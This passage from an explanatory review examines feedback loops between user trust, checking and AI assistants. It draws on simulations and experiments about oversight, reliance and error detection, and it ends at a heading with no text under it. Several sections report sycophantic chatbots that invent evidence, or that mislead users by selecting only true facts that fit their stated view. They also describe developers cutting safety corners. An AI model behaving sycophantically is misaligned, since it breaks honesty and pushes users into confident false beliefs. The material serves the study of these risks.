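A user can also become surer of her own idea while her opinion of the assistant stays the same. The analyst might suspect that freight costs explain a fall in profits, and the assistant might support the theory each time she mentions it. This loop is different from the one between trust and checking. It can occur without any rise in the model's confidence, and two papers from 2026 show that it can occur even when the user is careful.

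Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe. It is, but she starts at 50%. Each of 100 rounds goes as follows:

1. She voices one of the two views, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she thinks danger is 60% likely, she says "dangerous" 60% of the time.
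2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random, while a sycophantic reply says whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report of danger multiplies her odds of danger by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so one report takes her from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to voice that view next time and get more support for it. Once she has heard twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure that there is danger when there is none.

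When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users reached that point. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users reached it than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's view, misled fewer simulated users.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helped but did not solve the problem. When the user says the vaccine is dangerous, an impartial chatbot reports evidence of danger 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that must tell the truth can report such evidence whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence indicates danger, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). So as long as the user voices the false view, most of the evidence she hears supports it, even though every report is true.

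Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. She was misled much less often, but when up to half of the replies were sycophantic, she was still misled more often than by an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot keeps supporting her view, she can't be sure whether she is right or it is trying to please her. She soon notices if it flatters her nearly always, and stops listening. But if it flatters her only some of the time, its replies contain real information, so she is right to give them some weight, and an unlucky run can still convince her of something false. A chatbot that pleased her by selecting true facts was harder for her to detect than one that made facts up, and misled her more.

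The remaining risk is small for any one user. Someone who reasons perfectly and correctly understands how chatbots behave should be wrong at most about once in a hundred times when she is 99% sure. Real users don't reason this way, even after a warning, so the simulation is better evidence that a warning can't remove the problem than of how well one would work.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved a similar result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their analysis, a user who has seen some data *d* picks a hypothesis *h\** with probability *p*(*h\** | *d*) and tells the chatbot, which then makes up its next example as if *h\** were true. Averaged over the hypotheses users might pick, the new examples follow exactly the distribution users already expected, so the average belief in each hypothesis can't change.

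Individual beliefs do change, however. Suppose 100 people each give rule A, the true one, a 30% chance of being right and rule B a 70% chance. About 30 of them propose A, and about 70 propose B. If everyone keeps seeing examples that fit their own proposal, about 30 end up nearly certain of A and about 70 nearly certain of B, even though the average belief in A is still about 30%.

In one experiment, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "even numbers", but many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave participants more sequences, and they rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100.

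| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

By default, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In the study of students, the same generation of model did not become more agreeable with memory, so a model can pass one test of sycophancy and fail another. People who saw random sequences did best, but their change in confidence is less certain because 16% of them left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

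Neither paper measured how much people trusted the chatbot or checked its answers. Even so, a truthful but selective assistant would be hard to catch by checking. If the analyst asked whether freight costs explain the fall in profits, it could quote five accurate passages about freight and leave out the one about a price cut. She could look up all five, find nothing wrong, and become more confident in both her theory and the assistant.

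## Modelling the whole loop

Even if all four premises are true, trust won't necessarily keep rising unchecked. Finding an error still lowers the analyst's trust, and the outcome depends on whether this effect is stronger than everything that raises it. A mathematical model can combine the links and show what follows from them.

### A minimal model

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let *T* be the analyst's trust, meaning the share of the assistant's answers she believes are right. She checks in proportion to her doubt, so *v* = 1 − *T*. After each session her trust changes like this:

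new *T* = *T* + *α* × [(1 − *w*) × (1 − *e* × *v* × *d*) + *w* × *C* − *T*]

The product *e* × *v* × *d* is the share of all answers in which she found an error. The remaining share, 1 − *e* × *v* × *d*, seemed fine to her and includes the answers she did not check. *C* is the assistant's expressed confidence, and *w* is the weight she gives to that confidence instead of her own record. The bracket is the gap between how good the assistant seemed and how good she had thought it was. She closes a fraction *α* of that gap each session. Here *α* = 0.2 and, as before, *e* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.8.

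Suppose she ignores the assistant's confidence (*w* = 0) and starts at *T* = 0.5. She checks 50 answers out of 100, finds 4 errors, and concludes that 96% of the answers were fine. Her trust rises by a fifth of the gap between 0.50 and 0.96, to about 0.59. In the next session she checks 41 answers and finds about 3 errors. Each session multiplies her checking rate by 0.816, so she checks about 7% of answers after ten sessions and eventually almost none.

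| Assumption | Checked after ten sessions | Checked in the long run | Errors missed per session in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores confidence, and skipped answers count as right | 7% | 0% | 10.0 |
| She ignores confidence, and only checked answers count | 13% | 8% | 9.4 |
| *w* = 0.3, confidence fixed at 95% | 8% | 1.6% | 9.9 |
| *w* = 0.3, confidence fixed at 90% | 9% | 3.2% | 9.7 |
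| *w* = 0.3, confidence fixed at 60% | 17% | 12.7% | 9.0 |
| *w* = 0.3, confidence always equals her trust | 13% | 0% | 10.0 |

In the second row, trust settles at 0.92, slightly above the true 0.90 because some errors survive her checks. In the last row, which represents the fourth premise in its purest form, the assistant sounds exactly as sure as she is. Her checking falls more slowly than in the first row, but it still falls to zero. A fixed confidence of 90% keeps her trust below 1, but this assistant's confidence rises with hers.

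Nothing in the table accelerates. In the first row, trust rises by 9 points in the first session and by less than 2 in the tenth. Each row has a single fixed point, a value at which trust stops changing, and the analyst ends up there whether she starts out suspicious or enthusiastic. In two of the six rows that value is complete trust, so trust "runs away" there only in the sense that it drifts to the maximum.

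In the first row, the analyst would come to trust the assistant more even if half of its answers were wrong. She would find 20 errors in her first 50 checks and conclude that 80% of all answers were fine. Few people would reason this way. Her checking would stay steady at the original error rate only if each error she found counted 12.5 times as much as it does in the formula. In Li and Steyvers's dots experiment, wrong answers from the overconfident AI changed baseline trust only about 1.6 times as fast as right ones. But participants saw every outcome, so the experiment can't show how people would score answers they never checked.

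### Why calibrated confidence does not restore checking

The assistant that always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet the analyst ends up checking only 3.2% of its answers. Most of her trust comes from her own record, which looks nearly perfect because she rarely checks. The assistant's stated confidence of 90% lowers her trust only to about 97%.

If she instead believed the assistant completely (*w* = 1), her trust would settle at the correct value, 0.90, but she would check 10 answers and find only 0.8 errors, because the assistant gives every answer the same 90% confidence and she can't tell which ones to check. The underconfident assistant leaves her trust closest to the truth when *w* = 0.3, because its underconfidence offsets her record, which overstates its accuracy.

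Missing those errors may also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker should spend checking an AI's output. It predicts that, once the AI is accurate enough, further improvements don't reduce the errors that get past a well-calibrated worker, because the worker checks less.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance that an error survives *t* minutes of checking is exp(−*t* / 2), and that each surviving error costs 200 minutes. The analyst wants to minimise

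*t* + 200 × *e* × exp(−*t* / 2)

The best *t* is 2 × ln(100 × *e*). At an error rate of 10% she should spend 4.6 minutes on each answer, and at 5% she should spend 3.2 minutes. In both cases, 1 answer in 100 goes out wrong, so the whole benefit of the better assistant is the time she saves.

If she instead overtrusts the AI, believing its error rate is 5% when it is really 10%, she spends 3.2 minutes and lets through 2 wrong answers in 100. *Counting the Bandages* likewise predicts that, in general, misplaced trust makes work faster and worse, so a manager who measures only time will see it as an improvement.

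### Stuck trust and tipping points

The results in the table depend heavily on how the analyst scores the answers she skips. The first row assumes she counts them as right. The second assumes she ignores them, but also that she learns as much from two checks as from a hundred. A third possibility is that she fills in skipped answers with what she already believes, as the earlier research on selective feedback suggests people may do. Then (again with *w* = 0) the rule becomes

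new *T* = *T* + *α* × *v* × (0.92 − *T*)

Her trust now moves towards 0.92, but the size of each step depends on how much she checks. If she starts at 0.98, she checks 2 answers in 100 and her trust falls by about 0.02 percentage points in the first session. She needs about 100 sessions to reach 0.95. If only checked answers counted, she would need about three. This version fits the finding of Jones and colleagues that trust in language models starts high and persists without feedback, and the danger in it is that a mistaken first impression hardly ever changes.

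The other important assumption is that checking falls smoothly as trust rises. Suppose the analyst follows the break-even rule instead, checking everything while she believes the error rate is above 5% and nothing once she believes it is lower. Skipped answers again count as right. As long as she checks everything, 92% of answers seem fine to her, her trust stays at 0.92, and she has good reason to keep checking.

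Then she gets three sessions of easy questions, in which only 2 answers in 100 are wrong. Her trust rises just past 0.95 and she stops checking. When the hard questions return, she doesn't see the errors, so every session looks perfect and her trust climbs towards 1.

This version has two stable fixed points, with a tipping point at 0.95 between them. It also shows hysteresis, meaning that the system doesn't return to its earlier state when the conditions that changed it go away. The easy questions lasted three sessions, but their effect is permanent unless something outside the loop intervenes. A tipping point would also give the analyst or her manager much less warning than smooth drift would.

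### Models fitted to people

Researchers began fitting models of trust to behaviour long before chatbots. In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could automate some of the controls. When the equipment developed faults, trust fell over several trials instead of all at once.

Lee then used a time-series model to predict people's use of the automatic controllers from their trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance. In another of the experiments, operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. This supports the second premise more directly than most later work does, although the equipment's faults could have caused both the distrust and the extra monitoring.

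A time series describes how trust and use move together but doesn't explain how an operator decides. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, proposed a process with these steps:

1. The operator forms a belief about how capable the automation is. When its performance is visible, the belief moves towards the truth. When it isn't, the belief drifts back towards its starting value.
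2. Trust moves part of the way towards that belief, just as in the minimal model but with *α* = 0.5. Confidence in manual control changes in the same way.
3. The operator's preference is trust minus self-confidence, plus random variation.
4. An operator using the automation switches to manual control only when the preference falls below a negative threshold. To switch back, the preference must rise above a positive one.

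The thresholds that fit the data well were −0.27 and +0.27, with capability measured from 0 to 1. If two operators both have trust of 0.7 and self-confidence of 0.6, their preference is +0.1, which lies between the thresholds. An operator already using the automation will therefore keep using it, while one working by hand will continue by hand. Only their histories explain the difference. One person's behaviour can thus show hysteresis without a network of colleagues.

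Gao and Lee also simulated what happens when faulty equipment recovers. Operators who could see the equipment's performance while working manually went back to using it fairly soon. Those who could judge it only by using it tended to stay with manual control. The analyst has the reverse problem, in which misplaced trust lasts, because she sees the assistant's real quality only when she checks its work.

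Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people running a simulated juice plant, and it explained 74% to 79% of the variance in how much participants used the automation. The fit is close, but they had used the same data to find suitable parameter values. It also provides little evidence that trust has inertia. When the plant gave sound cues and manual faults came first, a version in which trust adjusted fully at every step explained 77% of the variance, against 79% for the version with inertia. Gao and Lee acknowledge that a good fit isn't enough to establish a theory.

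Lee's earlier time-series model needed people to rate their trust. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) inferred trust from behaviour with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of a few unobserved states, moves between them with certain probabilities, and behaves differently in each. They labelled their three states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted the AI's advice.

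The 245 participants each made 20 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. After each prediction, they found out whether they had been right. The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions to accept or reject the advice better than all the alternatives tested, including one in which people weighed costs against benefits.

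People in the high-trust state who had just accepted the AI's answer were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the answer had been right than if it had been wrong. Learning that an accepted answer was right mainly kept people from moving to a lower state and didn't make them more likely overall to move to a higher one. This again suggests that good experiences preserve trust more than they build it. People were also slightly more likely to stay in their current state when a wrong decision lost them 20 points instead of 5.

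Because the researchers defined the states by reliance, the model can't test whether trust causes reliance. It also requires the outcome of every decision, and Li and colleagues warn that it may not work where people get no immediate feedback, as would be the case in the analyst's loop.

### A population that stops checking

Biswas models checking as a separate choice and lets most errors go unseen. Each simulated user repeatedly chooses whether to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Users keep a running tally of how often the AI has been right (scored 1), partly right (½) and wrong (0), and trust is the score they expect.

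A verified answer adds its true result to the tally. An unchecked answer carries less weight and is recorded with an upward bias, so a wrong answer may count as partly right. This resembles the analyst's position, except that unchecked answers here still give some information about the AI's quality.

Suppose a user is deciding whether to accept the AI's answer or check it. She believes the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. If a right answer is worth 1, a partly right one 0.50 and a wrong one 0, accepting is worth 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. If checking would raise a partly right answer to 0.75 and turn a wrong answer into a right one 40% of the time, it is worth 0.80 + 0.075 + 0.04 = 0.915, a gain of 0.065 before subtracting the effort it takes. If she came to believe that the AI was right 95% of the time, partly right 3% and wrong 2%, checking would gain her only about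 0.016.

Users don't always take the better option. The odds of choosing one over another are exp(*θ* × the difference in value), where *θ* measures how strongly they respond to that difference. Biswas sets *θ* at 10. With a penalty of 0.10 for checking, verifying is worth 0.035 less to the first user than accepting, so her odds of verifying are exp(−0.35), or about 0.7 to 1. Leaving aside the option of working alone, she would verify about 41% of the time.

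When users can see their neighbours accepting answers unchecked, social proof raises the value of doing the same by *s* times the share of neighbours who did. If *s* = 0.3 and all of the user's neighbours accept unchecked answers, the odds of verifying fall to exp(−3.35), and she verifies about 3% of the time, even though her trust in the AI hasn't changed.

The full simulation had 400 users and ran for 100 rounds. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users verified 29.2% of the time without social proof and 0.4% of the time with it. Social proof also raised overreliance from 0.303 to 0.513. Users learning only from the AI didn't stop checking, which contradicts the first row of the minimal model. They kept checking partly because they still learned something about errors from unchecked use, and partly because random choice led some of them to check even when it wasn't worthwhile. In a trial with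 the poor AI, final trust was 0.534 when users learned without verifying and 0.497 when they verified, so the bias from unchecked answers was small.

Biswas also works out when social proof could create a tipping point. In a simplified version where everyone is alike, let *u* be the share of users accepting answers unchecked and *c* the advantage of being careful. The share is steady when

*u* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*θ* × (*s* × *u* − *c*)))

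The right side is an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is *θs* / 4. It can cross the straight line *u* three times only if that slope is more than 1, so there can be a tipping point only if *θs* > 4, which is called the fold condition. Here *θs* could reach 6, with *s* = 0.6. For a tipping point, the advantage of being careful must also be between about 0.26 and 0.34 in this case.

At *c* = 0.30, for example, the formula gives two stable outcomes, one in which 93% of users accept answers unchecked and one in which only 7% do. Two offices with the same assistant, work and people could end up at opposite extremes because they started differently. At *c* = 0.20 only the careless outcome is possible, and at *c* = 0.40 only the careful one.

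Yet the full simulation showed no hysteresis. Populations that started with high trust reached the same checking rate as those that started with low trust, at every strength of social proof and even when Biswas tripled *θ*. Users differed from one another, and how much they gained from being careful changed as they learned, so they didn't all reach the tipping point at the same time. Biswas therefore expects checking to erode gradually in practice, which would be harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

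Making checking visible reversed the decline. Biswas compared three changes, each starting from a population that could see unchecked use.

| Setting | Tasks checked | Regret (value lost compared with the best choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use visible | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking visible too | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social proof weakened by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking cut by 75% | 12% | 0.24 |

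The comparison favours visible checking, because Biswas made its social pull more than three times as strong as the pull towards unchecked use (1.0 against 0.3). A weaker pull gave only a partial recovery. So the simulation doesn't establish that a company would gain more by showing people their colleagues' checks than by making checks easier. It does suggest that easier checks might disappoint, because on these hard tasks they saved only about 0.11 per check on average, while the social pull towards unchecked use could reach 0.3.

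Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that delegation can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user saves effort but everyone is harmed as standards for shared knowledge decline. In this account, users keep to one way of working as long as enough of the AI's output is satisfactory, and change only after deciding that the AI is unreliable. The argument is theoretical, but it describes a harm that the analyst's own break-even calculation would leave out. Her colleagues may reuse her unchecked figures and assume that she checked them.

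### When the other side responds

In the models so far, users' behaviour does not change the AI. In Bashir and colleagues' evolutionary game, developers respond to users' checking. Successful strategies spread among both users and developers, and developers who cut corners save money but may face a penalty.

The analysis finds three stable outcomes. In the first, nobody uses AI and developers don't make it safe, which is stable when unsafe AI harms users. In the second, people use unsafe AI, which is stable when it is still useful to them and penalties are smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, AI is safe and widely used, which is stable when penalties exceed the cost of safety. If unsafe AI harms users and penalties exceed the cost of safety, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and the starting point determines which one is reached.

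In simulations where the penalty was smaller than the payoff developers gave up to be safe, the outcome depended on how much each check reduced a user's payoff. Safe AI was worth 4 units to a user. When the reduction was small, developers stayed safe. At 0.5 units, the population cycled as users stopped checking safe developers, more developers cut corners, and users became vigilant again. At 1 unit, checking collapsed, developers became unsafe and users gave up on AI.

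When simulated users learned by trial and error, developers continued to behave safely at higher checking costs, because some users kept monitoring them. At a checking cost of 2, 56% of developers were still safe when 10% of choices were random, but almost none were when only 1% were random. However, the cycles depend on users discovering that developers have become unsafe, which is much easier than finding the analyst's scattered errors.

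Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, model a more direct exchange between a user's trust and an AI's confidence. The simulated user's trust changes by this rule:

new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × the AI's confidence

This is the minimal model with *w* = 1 and *α* = 0.4. If trust starts at 0.2 and the AI's confidence is 0.8, trust rises to 0.44 in one round and to about 0.58 in the next. The user then repeats the AI's claim back to it between one and three times, more often when trust and confidence are both high. The repetitions contain no new evidence, but the AI may treat them as independent support and become more confident.

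The researchers tested this with two small open language models. After ordinary training on the task, eight repeated reports shifted the models' log-odds by about 1.0 and 1.1 on average. A shift of 1.0 raises a 50% belief to 73%. Training the models to recognise when reports came from the same source cut the shift by about 90% and also reduced drift in the simulated exchange with users. An analyst could start the same process by pasting last week's AI-written summary into this week's conversation. But Huang and colleagues chose the trust rule themselves, ran it for only three rounds and involved no human participants.

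Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, prove when this kind of double counting makes a whole group settle on a false belief. Imagine one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity from their own noisy measurements. The AI learns from everyone's beliefs and tells them its conclusion. People treat it as independent information, although it partly consists of what they told it. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight *λ*₁ and each person gives the AI's belief a weight *λ*₂, the group locks in to a false belief when

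(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which a belief's weight is multiplied on each trip from the people to the AI and back. If it is 1.1, a belief carries 2.6 times its original weight after ten trips. Early mistakes then grow exponentially, and new measurements can't correct them because they arrive at a steady rate. If it is 0.9, a belief carries less weight after each trip, and the group eventually finds the truth.

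With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. With a single user, *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ must exceed 1, so either the analyst or the assistant must give the other's belief more weight than its own. This much stronger condition suggests that double counting is a greater danger for a model trained on many users than for one person with a memory feature. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each voice less weight in a larger group. Their theorem leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people, both of which could pull beliefs back towards the truth.

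### Choosing between the models

A simulation can prove that certain assumptions are enough to produce a pattern, but not that people satisfy those assumptions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who reviews an AI agent's risky actions and gets tired as requests pile up. In the model, sending more actions for review beyond a certain point lets more dangerous ones through. The paper is unusually clear that this result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue and isn't a finding about real people.

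The result matters for the loop because the minimal model assumes that *d* never changes. If the analyst's detection rate instead fell as she checked more, with *d* = 0.8 − 0.5 × *v*, she would find 32% of errors by checking 80 answers in 100 but only 30% by checking them all. An experiment could test whether real reviewers tire this quickly.

None of the main models includes all four premises.

| Model | Confidence raises trust | Trust reduces checking | Some outcomes go unseen | The AI's side responds | Fitted to human behaviour |
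|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Lee | No | Only reliance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues (hidden Markov model) | No | Only reliance | No | No | Yes |
| Biswas | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bashir and colleagues | No | By definition | Yes | Yes, through developers | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | No checking | Yes | Yes | No |

Some models include a person's choice to check an answer, but they haven't been compared in detail with people's behaviour. The models that have been fitted to people leave that choice out. Fitting a model that includes checking to individual users over many sessions would require records of what each person checked, as well as what they accepted.

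The minimal model can be roughly compared with evidence on how people recover after a visible failure. In its first row, if a failure suddenly raises the analyst's checking from 7% to 50%, more than half of the increase is gone after three sessions. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that the extra care people took after a failure appeared short-lived. But many models would predict a temporary effect, including ones in which trust never drifts to 1, so this finding does little to distinguish between them.

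An experiment on how people judge unchecked answers would be more decisive. Researchers could give two groups the same assistant, with an error rate of about 8%, and have one group check 50 of every 100 answers and the other check 10. Both groups would then estimate the assistant's error rate. If people count unchecked answers as right, the first group should estimate about 4% and the second about 0.8%. If they assume unchecked answers are wrong as often as checked ones, both groups should estimate about 8%, and the main cause of the runaway in the minimal model would be absent.

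## How to measure drift across sessions

Researchers need separate records of the user and the assistant to distinguish drift from a justified response to a better assistant. The share of answers people accept is the easiest measure for workplaces to collect, but it mixes the user's behavior with the assistant's.

### Why a rising acceptance rate doesn't prove drift

Suppose a user receives 100 answers from an assistant in month 1 and another 100 in month 6. She rejects an answer only when she finds an error in it.

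| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 92 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 8 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 6 |
| Answers accepted | 88 | 98 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 25% |

She accepts 10 more answers in month 6. If she had still caught 60% of the errors, she would have caught 4.8 of the 8 and accepted 95.2 answers. The assistant's improvement therefore accounts for 7.2 of those 10 answers, and her catching a smaller share of the errors accounts for the other 2.8.

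This split depends on the order of calculation. If her catch rate falls to 25% while the assistant still makes 20 errors, acceptance rises by 7 points, and the assistant's improvement then adds only 3. The original order is better for measuring drift because it compares her with someone who has the same month-6 assistant and still catches errors as well as she used to.

Her manager would see fewer errors get through (6 instead of 8) and might be satisfied. But if the assistant went back to making 20 errors, perhaps because the work got harder, she would now miss 15 of them.

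Even the lower catch rate doesn't prove drift. She may be checking fewer answers, or she may be checking just as many but missing more errors because the improved assistant no longer makes obvious ones. Checking less may also be a sensible response to a better assistant. The samples are also small. If her underlying catch rate had not changed, a gap at least as large as the one between 12 of 20 and 2 of 8 would still turn up about one time in five.

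### Asking people how much they trust the assistant

Questionnaires are easy to run, but people's reliance can change while their answers stay the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI switched to correct advice in 39% of the cases where they had been wrong at first, compared with 30% for those who saw only the advice (p = 0.05). Yet average trust, measured with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", was 4.4 out of 7 in one group and 4.45 in the other.

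People's impressions of a system's accuracy can also change when its accuracy doesn't. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed constant. Participants who reviewed a system that located objects in images came to think it was getting less accurate, while those who reviewed a system that sorted texts by topic came to think it was getting more accurate. Researchers can detect this drift in belief only if they have a separate record of the system's accuracy.

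None of this measures how often people check a chatbot's answers. Pyae argues that checking may be a routine people follow whatever they think of the chatbot. If so, even a perfect measure of trust would be a poor predictor of how often they check.

### Inertia, learning and rounding

Another difficulty is that people often repeat the same rating. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials per task. After each trial, they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

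The paper compares these ratings with a Bayesian rule. Let *p* be a person's starting belief and *S* the number of past answers that this belief is worth. After seeing *r* right answers and *f* wrong ones, the person should believe

(*S* × *p* + *r*) / (*S* + *r* + *f*)

With *p* = 80% and *S* = 10, one wrong answer should lower the belief to 8/11 (73%), and one right answer should raise it to 9/11 (82%).

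Across all trials, reported beliefs moved about half as far as the rule predicts (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a full response). However, 67.3% of the ratings didn't change at all, and those that did change had a slope of 0.949, close to a full response. The overall slope therefore doesn't show that people learn from feedback at half the proper rate.

An unchanged rating doesn't prove an unchanged belief, though. Someone who starts at 80% and rounds to the nearest ten would still report 80% after three right answers in a row, although the rule now gives 85%, and would report 90% after the fourth. The figure of 0.949 also doesn't establish that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all, because selecting the ratings that moved also selects the larger movements.

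The researchers also tried to identify which of 18 models best described each person's ten ratings on a task. When they tested the procedure on simulated ratings from a known model, they correctly identified "no updating" 60% of the time, but some other models only 4%. Ten ratings are therefore too few to tell whether the analyst learns. Asking her less often, after more evidence has built up, would at least make a real change in her belief more likely to be larger than the rounding in her ratings.

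### Measuring what people do with advice

Behavioural measures compare a person's answer before and after the AI's advice. For numerical estimates, the usual one is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the analyst first estimates a company's revenue at $50 million, the assistant says $60 million, and she settles on $58 million, the weight is 0.8. The measure shows how far she moved, but not whether she should have. It is also undefined when her first estimate matches the assistant's.

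The switching rate does the same job for questions with distinct answers. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, and it too ignores who was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore divide it into two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
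- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share in which the person keeps the original answer, out of those where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the analyst and her assistant disagree on 30 yes-or-no questions in month 1 and another 30 in month 6. Each time, 20 are about filings, where the assistant is right on 16, and 10 are about tax, where it is right on 4. In month 1 she follows it on all the filing questions and half of the tax questions. In month 6 she follows it on 15 filing questions and all the tax questions, choosing without regard to which answers are right.

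| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 83% | 83% |
| RAIR | 90% | 80% |
| RSR | 30% | 10% |
| Final answers right, of 30 | 21 | 17 |

The switching rate doesn't detect any of the decline. RAIR and RSR do, but they don't show how much it hurt her results or what kind of mistake she was making. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find out both. It starts with the best policy available, which here is to follow the assistant on filings and her own judgement on tax. That policy gets 22 answers right and follows the assistant on 20 questions. She follows it on 25 in both months, so she relies on it too much in each.

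Someone who follows the assistant on 25 questions can get at most 21 right. The drop from 22 to 21 comes from relying on the assistant too much, and it is the same in both months. In month 6 she loses another 4 answers because she follows the assistant on the wrong questions. That is her main problem, and telling her to trust the assistant less would not address it. She would have done better to accept everything it said, which gets 20 right.

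Her regret is her total loss, which was 1 answer in month 1 and 5 in month 6. Regret can rank situations differently from a count of accepted errors. In Biswas's simulation without social influence, a good AI on hard tasks produced the highest regret (0.441) but an overreliance score of only 0.119. A poor AI on the same tasks produced more overreliance (0.280) and much less regret (0.167), partly because users had no good alternative. But calculating regret requires knowing how every option would have turned out, including those the user didn't choose, which is easy in a simulation but not in an office.

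All of these measures except regret also need the analyst's initial answer, and she usually asks the assistant because she doesn't have one. Requiring her to write one down could change her behaviour, since making people think before they see advice is one way to reduce overreliance. RAIR and RSR also leave out cases where she and the assistant make the same mistake, which are the errors she is least likely to find.

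Researchers have rarely followed any of these measures over time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that most treated each decision separately. Twenty used crowd workers or other people without expertise in the task.

### Skill at spotting errors and readiness to suspect them

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing errors. A person may be bad at telling wrong answers from right ones, or may need a lot of evidence before suspecting any answer. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that the user flags as suspicious and *F* the share of right answers that she flags. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, and the criterion, *c*, are

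*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the user is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a higher *c* means she is less inclined to suspect an error. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same method to advice, counting accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm.

Suppose the user whose catch rate fell from 60% to 25% also flagged 10% of the correct answers in month 1, then cleared them after a closer look.

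| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Month 6, if she has become less suspicious | 25% | 1.4% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Month 6, if she has become less able to tell | 25% | 10% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The catch rate is the same in both versions of month 6, so she needs to check her false alarms to tell which one happened.

Becoming less suspicious can be reasonable when an assistant improves. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common errors are, how well the person can detect them and how serious each kind of mistake is. Here the odds that an answer is right rise from 4 to 1 in month 1 to 11.5 to 1 in month 6. If the seriousness of each kind of mistake stays the same, the best *c* rises by ln(11.5 / 4) / 1.5, or about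 0.7, while hers rose by 0.9. If she had the best criterion in month 1, she should now flag about 33% of wrong answers, but she flags 25%. About 27 points of the fall from 60% would then be a sensible adjustment to a better assistant, and the other 8 would be drift.

The method works less well when people skip answers. If the user judged answers exactly as in month 1 but read only five in every twelve, she would flag 25% of the wrong ones and about 4% of the right ones. Her measured *d′* would fall from 1.5 to 1.1, although her skill had not changed. A researcher therefore needs to know which answers the user read.

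Small numbers are a problem too, because she is more likely to catch every error, which makes *d′* infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used signal detection to test whether people could recognise AI teammates, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Eight catches out of 8 then become 8.5 out of 9, or 94%.

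### An average that hid a large change

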